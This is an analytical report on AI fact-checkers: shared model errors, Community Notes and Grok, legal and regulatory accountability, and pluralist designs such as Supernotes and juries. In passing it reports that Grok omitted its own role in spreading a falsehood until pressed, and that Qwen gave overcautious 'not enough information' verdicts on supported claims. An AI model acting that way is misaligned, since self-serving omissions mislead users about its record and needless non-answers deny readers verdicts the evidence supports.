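Some of this overlap may not come from the models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models. Estimates from 30 models therefore carried about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Learning from similar text would produce this correlation, but so would oddly built questions or mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same error.

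### Shared errors in fact-checking

Most of these tests used exam questions. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, used a task closer to judging disputed claims. They gave open models 300 claims that professionals had checked, each with the professionals' evidence mixed with irrelevant passages. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B were both wrong on 124 of the claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of those. Qwen 27B matched the smaller Qwen 9B less often, giving the same wrong verdict on 65 of the 88 claims that both got wrong.

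These figures are less alarming than they look, because about 113 of Qwen 27B's 141 wrong verdicts were "not enough information", so many of the errors it shared with Gemma were probably excessive caution. For example, one claim named two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men, and neither model rated the claim as supported. Such a verdict tells readers too little, but it doesn't mislead them about what happened.

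In the same experiment, using several copies of one model improved accuracy only slightly. Asking Qwen 9B five times, with the passages in a different order each time, raised its correct verdicts from 186 to 196 out of 300.

The best objection to the premise about shared errors is that none of these studies measured how often human fact-checkers make the same mistakes. People read the same newspapers and fall for the same convincing fakes, so human fact-checkers could also share many errors. AI checkers also often disagree in real use, as Grok and Perplexity did on nearly half of the posts both had rated.

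Critics have also challenged broader claims that language models all respond alike. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known argument that models' open-ended writing is nearly uniform. It found that much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt, and that different prompting reliably made responses more varied. But two models can word their answers differently and still make the same factual mistake.

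AI models seem to share political slant less than factual errors, since Grok and GPT leaned towards opposite parties when researchers asked them whom to vote for. The third premise therefore supports the half of the conclusion about factual errors better than the half about owners' preferences. Comparing one owner's chatbot with a rival's should reveal the owner's preferences, but it can miss a mistake that most models share.

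### Whether the people who catch errors will stop

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of how good advice could undermine the knowledge it depends on. A good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who make the effort to learn acquire both, and their general knowledge also benefits everyone around them. Accurate personal advice from AI reduces the reward for that effort, so people learn less and contribute less to shared knowledge, which makes further learning less worthwhile.

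In the model, general knowledge eventually falls to zero if the AI is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response. Up to a point, a more accurate AI makes people better off, but beyond that it makes them worse off in the long run. The model isn't about fact-checking, but the same reasoning would apply to a reader who gets a free verdict and stops paying the newspaper whose reporter established the facts.

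Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell because people turned to AI. They also cite a study that found people were reading and writing Wikipedia articles less on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Participation in Community Notes has fallen too, though the decline began before AI wrote many notes.

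*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse is conditional, since people keep producing new knowledge if professional norms, curiosity or institutional duty keep them working. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model consists of identical groups of people with no overlapping generations, and argues that a more realistic population would change its main results about stability.

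Both objections weaken the prediction of total collapse more than they weaken the worry about fact-checking. A sense of duty may keep a reporter interested in the truth, but the reporter still needs a salary. However, fact-checkers can lose money for reasons unrelated to AI, as Meta's American partners did.

In the economic model, however, better pooling of knowledge that people have produced always makes society better off and collapse less likely. An AI checker does some of this pooling. When Grok passed on Factnameh's findings in many languages, it spread human work much further than Factnameh could have alone. Such answers do damage if they also take away the readers or donors who pay for the next investigation, but nobody has measured this effect for fact-checking.

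### How a false belief could become permanent

Mistakes might persist even if people kept gathering evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps taking new, slightly inaccurate measurements. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result, which people then use to update their own beliefs.

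The AI's trust in each person is λ₁ and each person's trust in the AI is λ₂. A value of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and 1 means giving it as much weight as one's own. The flaw is double counting. The AI's report already contains each person's earlier belief, but people treat it as independent evidence. Beliefs lock in on a false value when

> (*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Suppose 100 people each have one unit of confidence in their belief, and the AI's trust in each person and each person's trust in the AI are both 0.2. The AI collects 100 × 0.2 = 20 units, and each person takes 20 × 0.2 = 4 units back from its report. Confidence quadruples without any new evidence, and after a few rounds new measurements hardly count. If the number of people multiplied by the two trust values (here 4) is 1 or less, new evidence outweighs this feedback and the group finds the true value.

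With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in, but only under the strong assumptions that the people never talk to one another, that nobody corrects for the double counting, and that the AI adds up confidence without limit as more people join. If the AI treated the 100 users as a single voice, giving each a weight of 1/100, the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The theorem shows only that the group will settle on something other than the exact truth, not how far off it will be.

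Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model. The copies held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had learned its views from them. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. But people differ far more than copies of one model do, so the simulation probably overstates how easily opinions converge.

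The researchers also examined about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. This variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The trend turned downwards when new versions arrived, as the hypothesis predicts, though Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why. Less varied messages are not evidence of false beliefs, since people may have found a few uses they liked.

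*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a related loop. People repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts and of an AI trained on the population's beliefs. A large group whose members mostly listen to one another already has too much weight in the final consensus, and an AI that retrains quickly on current opinion learns this distortion and feeds it back. If the AI updates faster than a certain speed, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves on having no AI, but a slower AI can be an improvement.

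Several local or specialised aggregators do better than a single global one in this model, because an error on one topic doesn't spread to the others. Replacing them with a global aggregator always makes learning worse on at least one topic. However, the model leaves out fact-checking, since each person receives one piece of evidence at the start and never looks for more.

Real fact-checkers can examine evidence directly. Qiu and colleagues list fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from imitating people, among the forces that could prevent lock-in. How well these work will depend on the claim. If every chatbot says a polling place closes later than it does, voters will discover the error that evening. If they all repeat an error about a massacre in 1920, no event will expose it, so someone has to check an archive. The conclusion that mistakes can persist unnoticed is therefore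 most plausible for claims that few people have reason to test.

The evidence for the other half of the conclusion, about owners' preferences, is mixed. Users caught several changes to Grok within hours or days, but mostly because the results were bizarre or the instructions were public.

### The case for AI checkers

Defenders of AI fact-checking can reply that the older system was concentrated too. A few news agencies supply much of the world's foreign news, and a small minority of volunteers wrote a large share of Community Notes. This is a fair reason not to idealize the older system. But those volunteers were separate people whose judgements no one could have changed all at once, whereas an AI system's operator could change its judgements overnight by adding a sentence to its system prompt.

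Defenders can also point out that AI makes checking easy for people whom newsrooms never served. Grok answers questions about far more posts than Community Notes covers. Without an AI verdict, many users would rely on a quick search or a guess, not a professional fact-check.

People can also compare rival systems, but they learn less from agreement when the systems share errors. Suppose two checkers are each right 90 percent of the time. When they agree, they are right about 99 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but about 93 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.56, which is barely better than asking one of them. Disagreement is still useful because it proves that at least one checker is wrong, but shared errors make it rarer. They therefore weaken one of Lange's safeguards, that people should reconsider when a comparably reliable source disagrees.

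Many people may not compare chatbots at all. Most participants in the second experiment by He, Horne and Nevo chose the chatbot aligned with their own politics.

*Who Checks the Fact Checkers* argues that relying on AI, or on AI guided by expert consensus, to resist misinformation risks overconfidence in fallible authorities. It argues instead for a decentralised approach, inspired by John Stuart Mill, in which AI supports public argument among people rather than settling it. This would reduce the risk of everyone making the same mistake, but it helps less when someone needs to know within minutes whether a video is real.

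A more centralised response would be to set standards of truthfulness for AI and create institutions to enforce them. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposes evaluating systems before and after release for "negligent falsehoods", roughly those an AI should have been able to avoid. It also warns that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship and propaganda. Users of a biased chatbot can switch to a rival, but a captured evaluator could push every chatbot towards the same falsehood and penalise any that contradicted it.

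## Ways to hold AI fact-checkers to account

A company has to answer for its AI fact-checker only if someone can find an error, confront the company with it, and impose consequences if the company ignores it. Each mechanism in the table covers part of this process.

| Mechanism | Who answers to whom | For what | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published instructions and code | Developer to the public | How it told the system to behave | Bad publicity |
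| Open data | Platform to researchers and journalists | The system's overall record | Bad publicity |
| Labels on AI output | Platform to readers | Disclosing that AI wrote the text | Mostly bad publicity |
| Linked evidence | Developer to readers | The basis for one verdict | Readers may reject the verdict |
| Public correction log | Developer to past and future readers | Known errors | Lost trust |
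| Appeal | Developer to the person corrected | One verdict about that person or their post | Having to change the verdict |
| Outside audit | Company to an auditor, and often a regulator | Duties set by law or contract | Orders and fines, if a regulator acts |
| Legal liability | Company to a court | False statements that harm someone | Court orders and damages |

### What X opens and what it keeps closed

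Anyone can download the notes and ratings on Community Notes and rerun X's scoring code. Nudo and colleagues did so, and outsiders have learned much of what they know about AI notes from the same data. But Miller and colleagues say X releases each note's status 48 hours late, when most people who will see the post have already seen it. X also doesn't have to respond to what outsiders find, as Indicator learned when it asked about suspected coordinated rating.

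The Community Writer is partly open too. Its licence lets anyone copy and change the code. The release contains the full prompts for both writing models and all four rejectors, the training code for the models that choose posts and delete notes, and a list of the accounts X's team has used. A reader who wonders why the bot wrote a note can look up its instructions.

CN Grok and the Helpfulness Rejector are custom versions of Grok, and outsiders can't inspect how X trained them. Training could have made CN Grok more reluctant to correct one party without changing the published prompt. Developers of rival AI writers could test for this, because AI writers with enough approved notes get the same feeds as the Community Writer. They could take posts that later received someone else's note and compare how often the Community Writer had not written a note for each party. The result might soon be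 out of date, because the team keeps changing the system. It paused updates to the code, models and feeds for four weeks in June 2026 to describe a stable version.

xAI publishes the system prompt for its Grok chatbot. Users found an instruction in it protecting Musk and Trump and got it removed, which is the best evidence that openness works. But the published file can be incomplete, as it was in July 2025.

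### What Meta and TikTok disclose

Meta and TikTok have added their own versions of Community Notes, but they give researchers a poor view of what users see. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes a test the two ran around the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. They recorded every post that Instagram and TikTok recommended to their test accounts, then requested the same posts through the companies' research interfaces. Meta's interface leaves out accounts with few followers, which alone removed 49 percent of the Instagram posts. Between 18 and 23 percent of the TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts.

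The interfaces also omit details of the posts that remain. TikTok sends 186 pieces of information to a user's browser and offers researchers 32 of them. For an Instagram post, the figures are 236 and 100. Moderation labels and AI labels are among the missing details, so a researcher can't use these interfaces to study whether an AI label slows the spread of a false post. The test covered posts but not the notes under them, so it is weak evidence of how open either company is about its notes.

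X publishes its notes but has restricted access to the posts they are attached to, which researchers need to check whether a note is right. Its terms forbade researchers to collect posts themselves, while it sold access to similar data for $5,000 a month.

### AI practice beside the fact-checkers' code

Professional fact-checking organisations that sign the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles must pass an independent review. The table compares the code's main requirements with practice on X.

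| The code requires | AI note writers | Grok's public replies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review of the organisation | An automated check of 50 notes, which doesn't test whether they are true | Nobody reviews replies before users read them |
| Non-partisanship and fairness | Raters who usually disagree must both approve a note | xAI's instructions have asked for sources from all sides, but testers have found political slants |
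| Transparent sources | At least 95 percent of trial notes must have working links | About 30 percent of answers in early 2026 gave a source that readers could check |
| Transparent methods | The Community Writer's code and prompts are public, but its custom models' training is not | The system prompt is public, but may be incomplete |
| Open corrections | Writers can delete notes and raters can get them hidden, with no duty to explain the error | No duty to tell earlier readers |

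AI note writers come closest to meeting the code on fairness, and also on sources if a working link is enough. Grok falls short of the code on nearly every point.

Labels do little to close these gaps. X marks AI notes with purple text on the rating form and on each note's own page, but raters in Li and Bakker's study still tended to prefer the labelled notes. A label shows that AI wrote a note but doesn't help people find mistakes in it. Linked evidence does help, though readers still miss many mistakes even with the documents in front of them.

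AI practice differs most from the code in how it handles corrections. The account that misdated the Boston video posted a correction, but that was its operator's choice. A proper correction log would list each wrong verdict, when it appeared, roughly how many people saw it and what the developer changed. A chatbot could also notify everyone who received the wrong answer, which a newspaper can't do.

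### What professional fact-checkers want

For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 fact-checkers whose organisations have signed the code and work in 41 countries. One called community notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented", and many others agreed. Some used notes as an early warning of which claims were spreading. But they complained that nobody can tell who writes and rates the notes or what standards apply, and that participation is uneven. One fact-checker in Southeast Asia rarely saw a note.

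Many fact-checkers already used AI to transcribe interviews, gather evidence and find earlier fact-checks. They thought it could draft notes faster than volunteers, but feared invented sources, bias and missing context about local politics. They wanted people to supervise anything it published. Community Notes partly meets this requirement because raters must approve each note, but Grok's replies don't meet it at all.

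The interviews took place between May and September 2025, when X had only just started letting AI write notes. Most of these opinions about AI notes were therefore predictions based on the fact-checkers' experience with other tools.

Bozkurt and colleagues propose a three-part design based on the interviews. Users flag posts, and an AI sorts them. Volunteers with AI help then handle simple cases, such as an old photograph presented as new, a misattributed quotation or a claim that someone has already checked. Professionals investigate claims that are highly contested, need expertise or could do serious harm, as well as difficult cases that volunteers pass to them. Bozkurt and colleagues also propose that platforms pay fact-checkers and give volunteers better incentives.

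If an AI sorted posts and sent the hardest ones to professional fact-checkers, a named organisation with a corrections policy would answer for those verdicts. However, this gives the AI a lot of power. If it classed a dangerous rumour as simple, the professionals might never see it, so someone would have to audit its sorting as well as the final verdicts. Nobody has tested the whole design, and fact-checkers have an interest in a system that pays them. Critics who think professional fact-checkers lean left would also object to giving them the most contested claims.

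### Complaints and lawsuits

An appeal matters most to the person a verdict is about. On Community Notes, a post's author who disputes a note has to persuade the kind of people who approved the note, usually before its status locks. Someone who disputes a chatbot's verdict may not know whom to ask.

According to the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the activist and filmmaker Robert Starbuck complained publicly in December 2023 that Google's chatbot had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him that day, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department in July and August 2025. His lawsuit lists 22 false statements, many about crimes, that he says came after those letters.

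On 24 July 2026, the court refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. Judges assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so the decision doesn't establish that Google is liable. If the court treats Starbuck as a public figure, he must prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Dated complaints could help him prove this, which gives companies a reason to take complaints seriously but could also tempt them to make complaining harder.

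Starbuck claims that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, a figure that came from Google's own AI. Google replied that the number is unreliable because his case is that the AI makes things up. That objection is fair, but only Google is likely to have records of how many people saw the answers.

No court has yet ruled in any of the best-known American suits that an AI company defamed someone. The Daily Upside (2025) reports that a judge dismissed the radio host Mark Walters's case against OpenAI because the journalist who received the false answer had recognised it as a hallucination. Starbuck and Meta settled an earlier case. The solar company Wolf River Electric may have a stronger claim. It says customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI summary falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued it. Quinn Emanuel puts Wolf River's claim at more than $100 million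 and reports that the case returned to a Minnesota state court in January 2026.

German courts have acted faster. On 23 September 2025, a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop spreading a false statement about the campaign group Campact through the Grok account on X, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. heise online then asked Grok whether taxes fund Campact and reported the result in *LG Hamburg*. Grok correctly answered no and mentioned that misinformation was circulating, but its answer left out its own part in this until heise online asked. Although the order had fixed Grok's answer, it did nothing for people who had already read the false one.

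According to Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, a Munich court held Google directly liable on 28 May 2026 for false statements about two publishers in its AI summaries. The ruling, LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026), forbids Google from linking one of them to fraud, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. ASIS International reports that a disclaimer telling users to check the answers didn't protect Google, which plans to appeal. Both German orders are provisional.

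Liability has the toughest consequences of these mechanisms but covers few of AI checkers' errors. A reply that wrongly confirms that an airport was bombed may mislead thousands of people without defaming anyone. Lawsuits may also discourage public correction logs, because a company that lists its errors gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Lawmakers could reduce this deterrent by limiting damages for companies that promptly correct a false statement and notify the people who received it.

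### Audits and the European rules

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their services, including risks to public debate and elections. Outside auditors then check whether the platforms comply. X has had a lot of influence over what its auditors examine. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that none of X's three yearly risk reports mentioned Grok, and argues that the law required X to include it. Bekavac and Palmieri write that auditors have mostly checked whether procedures exist. X received the only critical audit report of the first round and then changed auditors.

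The law has had more effect on access to data. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the act. Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that X had broken several transparency duties, including those on its paid blue check marks and its advertising archive. Bekavac and Palmieri attribute €40 million of the fine to failures in giving researchers access to data.

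X has since promised to give approved researchers free access to public data and to lift its ban on them collecting it themselves. It has until January 2027 to deliver, and an outside audit will follow, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient, partly because of how X proposed to audit it. A good audit would compare what researchers receive with what users see, as Bekavac and Palmieri did for Instagram and TikTok.

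X is contesting the fine in court. In September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support X (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

The European Commission also opened a case about Grok in January 2026, and Vergnolle's article shows that it was still undecided in early December. The case concerns illegal content, especially sexualised images of real people, and whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) doesn't mention wrong verdicts. An earlier case, from December 2023, did cover how well Community Notes counters manipulation.

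The Grok case could still affect fact-checking. If the Commission decides that X must assess Grok, X's future reports should have to cover how Grok's answers affect elections. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) describes rules that also let approved researchers request platforms' internal data on such risks. If those rules cover Grok, researchers might be able to study records that are now closed to them.

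### American rules on neutrality

The US government uses its purchasing power to set standards for AI models. President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", applies two principles to language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can easily see them.

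The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued in December 2025, sets out what federal agencies must require from AI vendors. Every vendor must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model and its risks, user guides and a way to report violations. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, the results of political bias tests and any changes made to satisfy foreign governments. A vendor that refuses to fix a violation can lose its contract. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. It gives agencies information that Grok's ordinary users lack, but doesn't require anyone to publish that information. It also doesn't govern chatbots that the public uses.

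The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has already changed the wording of a contract clause it based on the principles. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir had major concerns about the draft, and the "unbiased AI principles" were among the disputed parts (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version mostly drops that term and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and overrides conflicting company policies (law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). A day later, the Pentagon issued its own template contract language and called compliance with the White House directives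 mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The main objection is that a government that enforces neutrality also gets to define it. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which DEI's supporters see as a matter of fairness. Officials could also influence verdicts without banning any, because the October clause lets them test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that under the June draft, the government could also keep its test questions secret until it acted on the results. A company that doesn't know which answers officials will object to has a reason to soften all of them, and may find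 it cheaper to give every customer the same cautious model.

Supporters can reply that any customer may set standards, and that a company can sell the government a separate version. Most of the guidance also concerns access to documents rather than individual verdicts. These points are a good defence of the disclosure rules, since reading a system prompt doesn't dictate an answer, but a weak defence of bias tests whose criteria officials can choose. Those tests would be easier to justify if the government published sample questions and its scoring rules in advance, gave written reasons for a suspension and let someone outside the administration hear the company's appeal.

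## Ways to include several viewpoints

Whoever enforces neutrality also gets to define it. One way around this problem is a pluralist fact-checking system, which lets people or models with different viewpoints help decide the verdict, or at least shows readers where those viewpoints differ. Such a system doesn't have to treat every claim as equally likely. For example, Trump sent troops to Los Angeles in June 2025, and a reply that gave two sides on whether he did would be wrong.

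### Three meanings of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. Giving several answers is appropriate only when no single one is established as correct.

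Using popularity to decide which views are reasonable is risky in fact-checking. A false rumour about a vote count could pass as reasonable if a third of voters believed it. A checker can avoid this by considering popularity only on questions of value and relying on evidence for questions of fact.

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for a model to be pluralist. The table applies them to the claim that Trump was right to send the troops, supposing that 45 percent of Americans agree, 50 percent disagree and 5 percent are unsure.

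| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overton: shows the range of reasonable answers | Explains that supporters wanted to protect federal officers and buildings, while opponents thought the state could cope and should have been asked | Presents a weak position as the equal of a strong one |
| Steerable: answers from a chosen perspective | Argues, on request, as someone who puts public order first | The reader hears only one side |
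| Distributional: matches the spread of opinion in a population | Answers "yes" in about 45 of 100 conversations and "no" in about 50 | Each reader gets one answer by lottery |

Overton pluralism, named after the range of ideas that a society finds acceptable, suits fact-checking best. Distributional pluralism is more useful for simulating a population, such as to test a survey. It also requires someone to choose the population, and Californians may divide differently from Americans as a whole. A fact-checker can instead report a poll to show how opinion is divided.

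An Overton answer can create false balance if it includes positions with hardly any support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they cite earlier research in which models struggled to do so. A method in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) may help. Its explanations point to the exact passages where pieces of evidence agree or conflict, and they reflected the models' actual uncertainty better than explanations from ordinary prompting.

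*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that even a single small model can learn to present a range of views. Readers then see more viewpoints, but the company that trains the model is still the only one deciding which views are reasonable.

### Many writers, one set of raters

On Community Notes, human raters decide which AI-drafted notes appear. The open interface also lets outside developers use other companies' models to compete with X's own bot. For example, nathanpmyoung's bot used Perplexity to search and Claude to write, and its notes got over 700,000 views in about three weeks.

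Competition between writers adds less variety than it seems to, because they all need approval from the same raters. Li and colleagues suggest grouping near-identical drafts and showing raters a small, varied selection. This would save raters time, but whoever grouped the drafts would decide which ones raters didn't see.

Another approach is to merge notes, since several people may each write part of a good correction without any of their notes being approved. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a post saying that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. One note said Biden lacked the authority, another said he wouldn't do it anyway, and a third said his administration planned to keep medical debt off credit reports. The AI-written "Supernote" combined the points about authority and credit reports.

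To produce a Supernote, GPT-4o mini writes 100 candidates from different selections of the existing notes. A second model, trained on 2.1 million past ratings, predicts how a random sample of raters would vote on each candidate, and X's formula turns the predicted votes into a score. Other checks remove candidates that contain speculation, argumentative language or new links, and the highest-scoring remaining candidate becomes the Supernote.

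De and colleagues asked 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts, without knowing which was which. The participants preferred the Supernote 75.2 percent of the time. In a follow-up, 20 people preferred Supernotes to randomly chosen candidates 61.5 percent of the time, so predicting the votes improves on AI summarising alone.

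However, the test favoured Supernotes because De and colleagues used only posts where predicted votes had scored the Supernote above the existing notes and above 0.40, the threshold for showing a note. With real votes, Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the best existing notes 0.24. The predictions were therefore too optimistic, and a typical Supernote would have stayed hidden. Each note received only about five ratings, so individual scores are rough.

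Merging notes also preserves their mistakes. The Supernote on medical debt cites a Supreme Court ruling about student loans as evidence that a president can't cancel medical debt. Applying that ruling to medical debt is a legal inference, and the system never opened the linked pages to check whether they supported it. De and colleagues leave that check to future work.

### Juries of ordinary people

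A platform can also ask for verdicts from randomly chosen people, with equal numbers from each political side. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had 1,128 Americans rate 207 articles that Facebook's systems had selected as candidates for fact-checking. Participants read only the headline and opening lines, while three professional fact-checkers researched each article.

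The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. When participants knew who had published the article, the average rating from eight of them had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and the average from 22 had a correlation of 0.66. Comparing these figures with the 0.62 favors the crowd, because an average of three fact-checkers is less erratic than any one of them. If the three varied equally, the crowd of 22 would have a correlation of about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, only slightly below the 0.62 between fact-checkers, even though the participants did no research.

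A crowd of 26 people, given one true article and one that was not true, rated the true one higher 86 percent of the time. The figure was 90 to 92 percent for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and 74 to 78 percent for those on which they disagreed. Some of that drop reflects doubt about the fact-checkers' verdicts, which served as the reference. Still, the evidence for lay juries is weakest on contested claims, where a platform would most want to use them.

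People seem willing to accept such juries. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans to rate hypothetical panels that decide whether posts are harmfully misleading. Participants had to imagine disagreeing with the panel's decision. On a seven-point scale, a panel of three subject experts scored 4.17, and a politically balanced jury of three ordinary people scored 3.61. The jury scored 4.15 when it had 30 members who had passed a test of news knowledge and could discuss the case. Increasing the jury to 3,000 members did not raise the score further.

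In a survey from the summer of 2023, a computer algorithm scored 2.97, slightly above a coin flip at 2.78. Participants may not have pictured a chatbot that explains its reasons. Republicans preferred the best lay juries to the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the experts.

### Panels of models

A company can ask several AI models about the same claim and report how their answers differ. Perplexity has sold this to subscribers since February 2026 as Model Council. It sends a question to three models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, according to CIOL. A "synthesizer" model then writes a combined answer showing where the three agree and differ, according to *Perplexity Launches "Model Council" to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*.

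In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their company's panel of three models from different providers on 29,320 claims, each paired with a document that did or didn't support it. The panel's balanced accuracy was 79.5 percent, compared with 77.9 and 77.3 percent for two of its members alone. On a smaller sample, the panel did not significantly outperform its third and strictest member.

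The panel counted evidence against a claim only if two models agreed. Its rate of wrongly rejecting supported claims was 2.7 percentage points lower than the strictest model's, but its rate of catching unsupported claims was also 2.0 points lower. Requiring agreement has much the same effect on Community Notes.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that disagreement within a panel helps to separate wrong answers from right ones, which makes it a useful warning. But such disagreement may be very common. Pavlíček and colleagues describe an earlier system in which three judges from different model families disagreed on about half of the claims, so readers would often get a split verdict.

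Agreement is harder to interpret because models share many errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents built on different models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, and ten copies of one model to about 1.4. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such figures depend on how much agreement one expects, since many models get the same hard questions wrong. That affects how far shared errors can be attributed to the models rather than the questions, but a reader who sees three models agree on a wrong answer is misled either way. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models assessing transcripts of maths tutoring agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with human judges.

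Even when models are given opposing roles, one of them can largely determine the verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues built a "Tribunal" in which two models proposed evidence and an auditor judged it. Replacing the auditor changed the outcomes, but replacing the models that proposed evidence hardly did. The Tribunal was right on 153 to 164 of 300 claims, compared with 186 for the best single model. It scored lower mostly because it abstained on almost half the claims.

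### Drafting what a group agrees on

The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is designed to find common ground rather than give a verdict. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to simulate an election among the statements. Members then vote on the leading statements and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

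*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) found in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, in 56 percent of cases according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which didn't happen in discussions without a mediator. The final statements gave minority views slightly more than their proportional weight, so they didn't simply repeat the majority's view.

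These groups had at most five members. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that statements for much larger groups could become short and bland. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, then combining the tables in stages. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage and see where their own view was dropped.

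For fact-checking, the larger problem is that the original design deliberately did not check whether the opinions were true. If all five members believe a false rumour, a statement that repeats it may please everyone. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues propose giving participants vetted information or letting them challenge one another's factual claims. Either would help, but someone would have to vet the information.

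### Who can change the verdict

To see whether a design spreads power, it helps to ask who could change the answer to one question without persuading anybody else.

| Design | Who controls the verdict | What the design spreads |
|---|---|---|
| One model that lists several views | The company that runs it | Wording |
| Competing AI writers | The raters, whoever wrote the draft | Wording and the choice of posts |
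| Human raters judging AI drafts | The raters, under a scoring rule that X sets | Power over drafts that reach them |
| Supernotes | The raters if they vote on the result, otherwise the model that predicts their votes | Wording, unless raters vote |
| Panel of models | Whoever picks the models and combines their answers | Reliance on suppliers, but not the operator's power |
| Balanced lay jury | The jurors, once someone has chosen the case | Power |
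| Habermas Machine | The participants, who choose from the AI's drafts | Some power |

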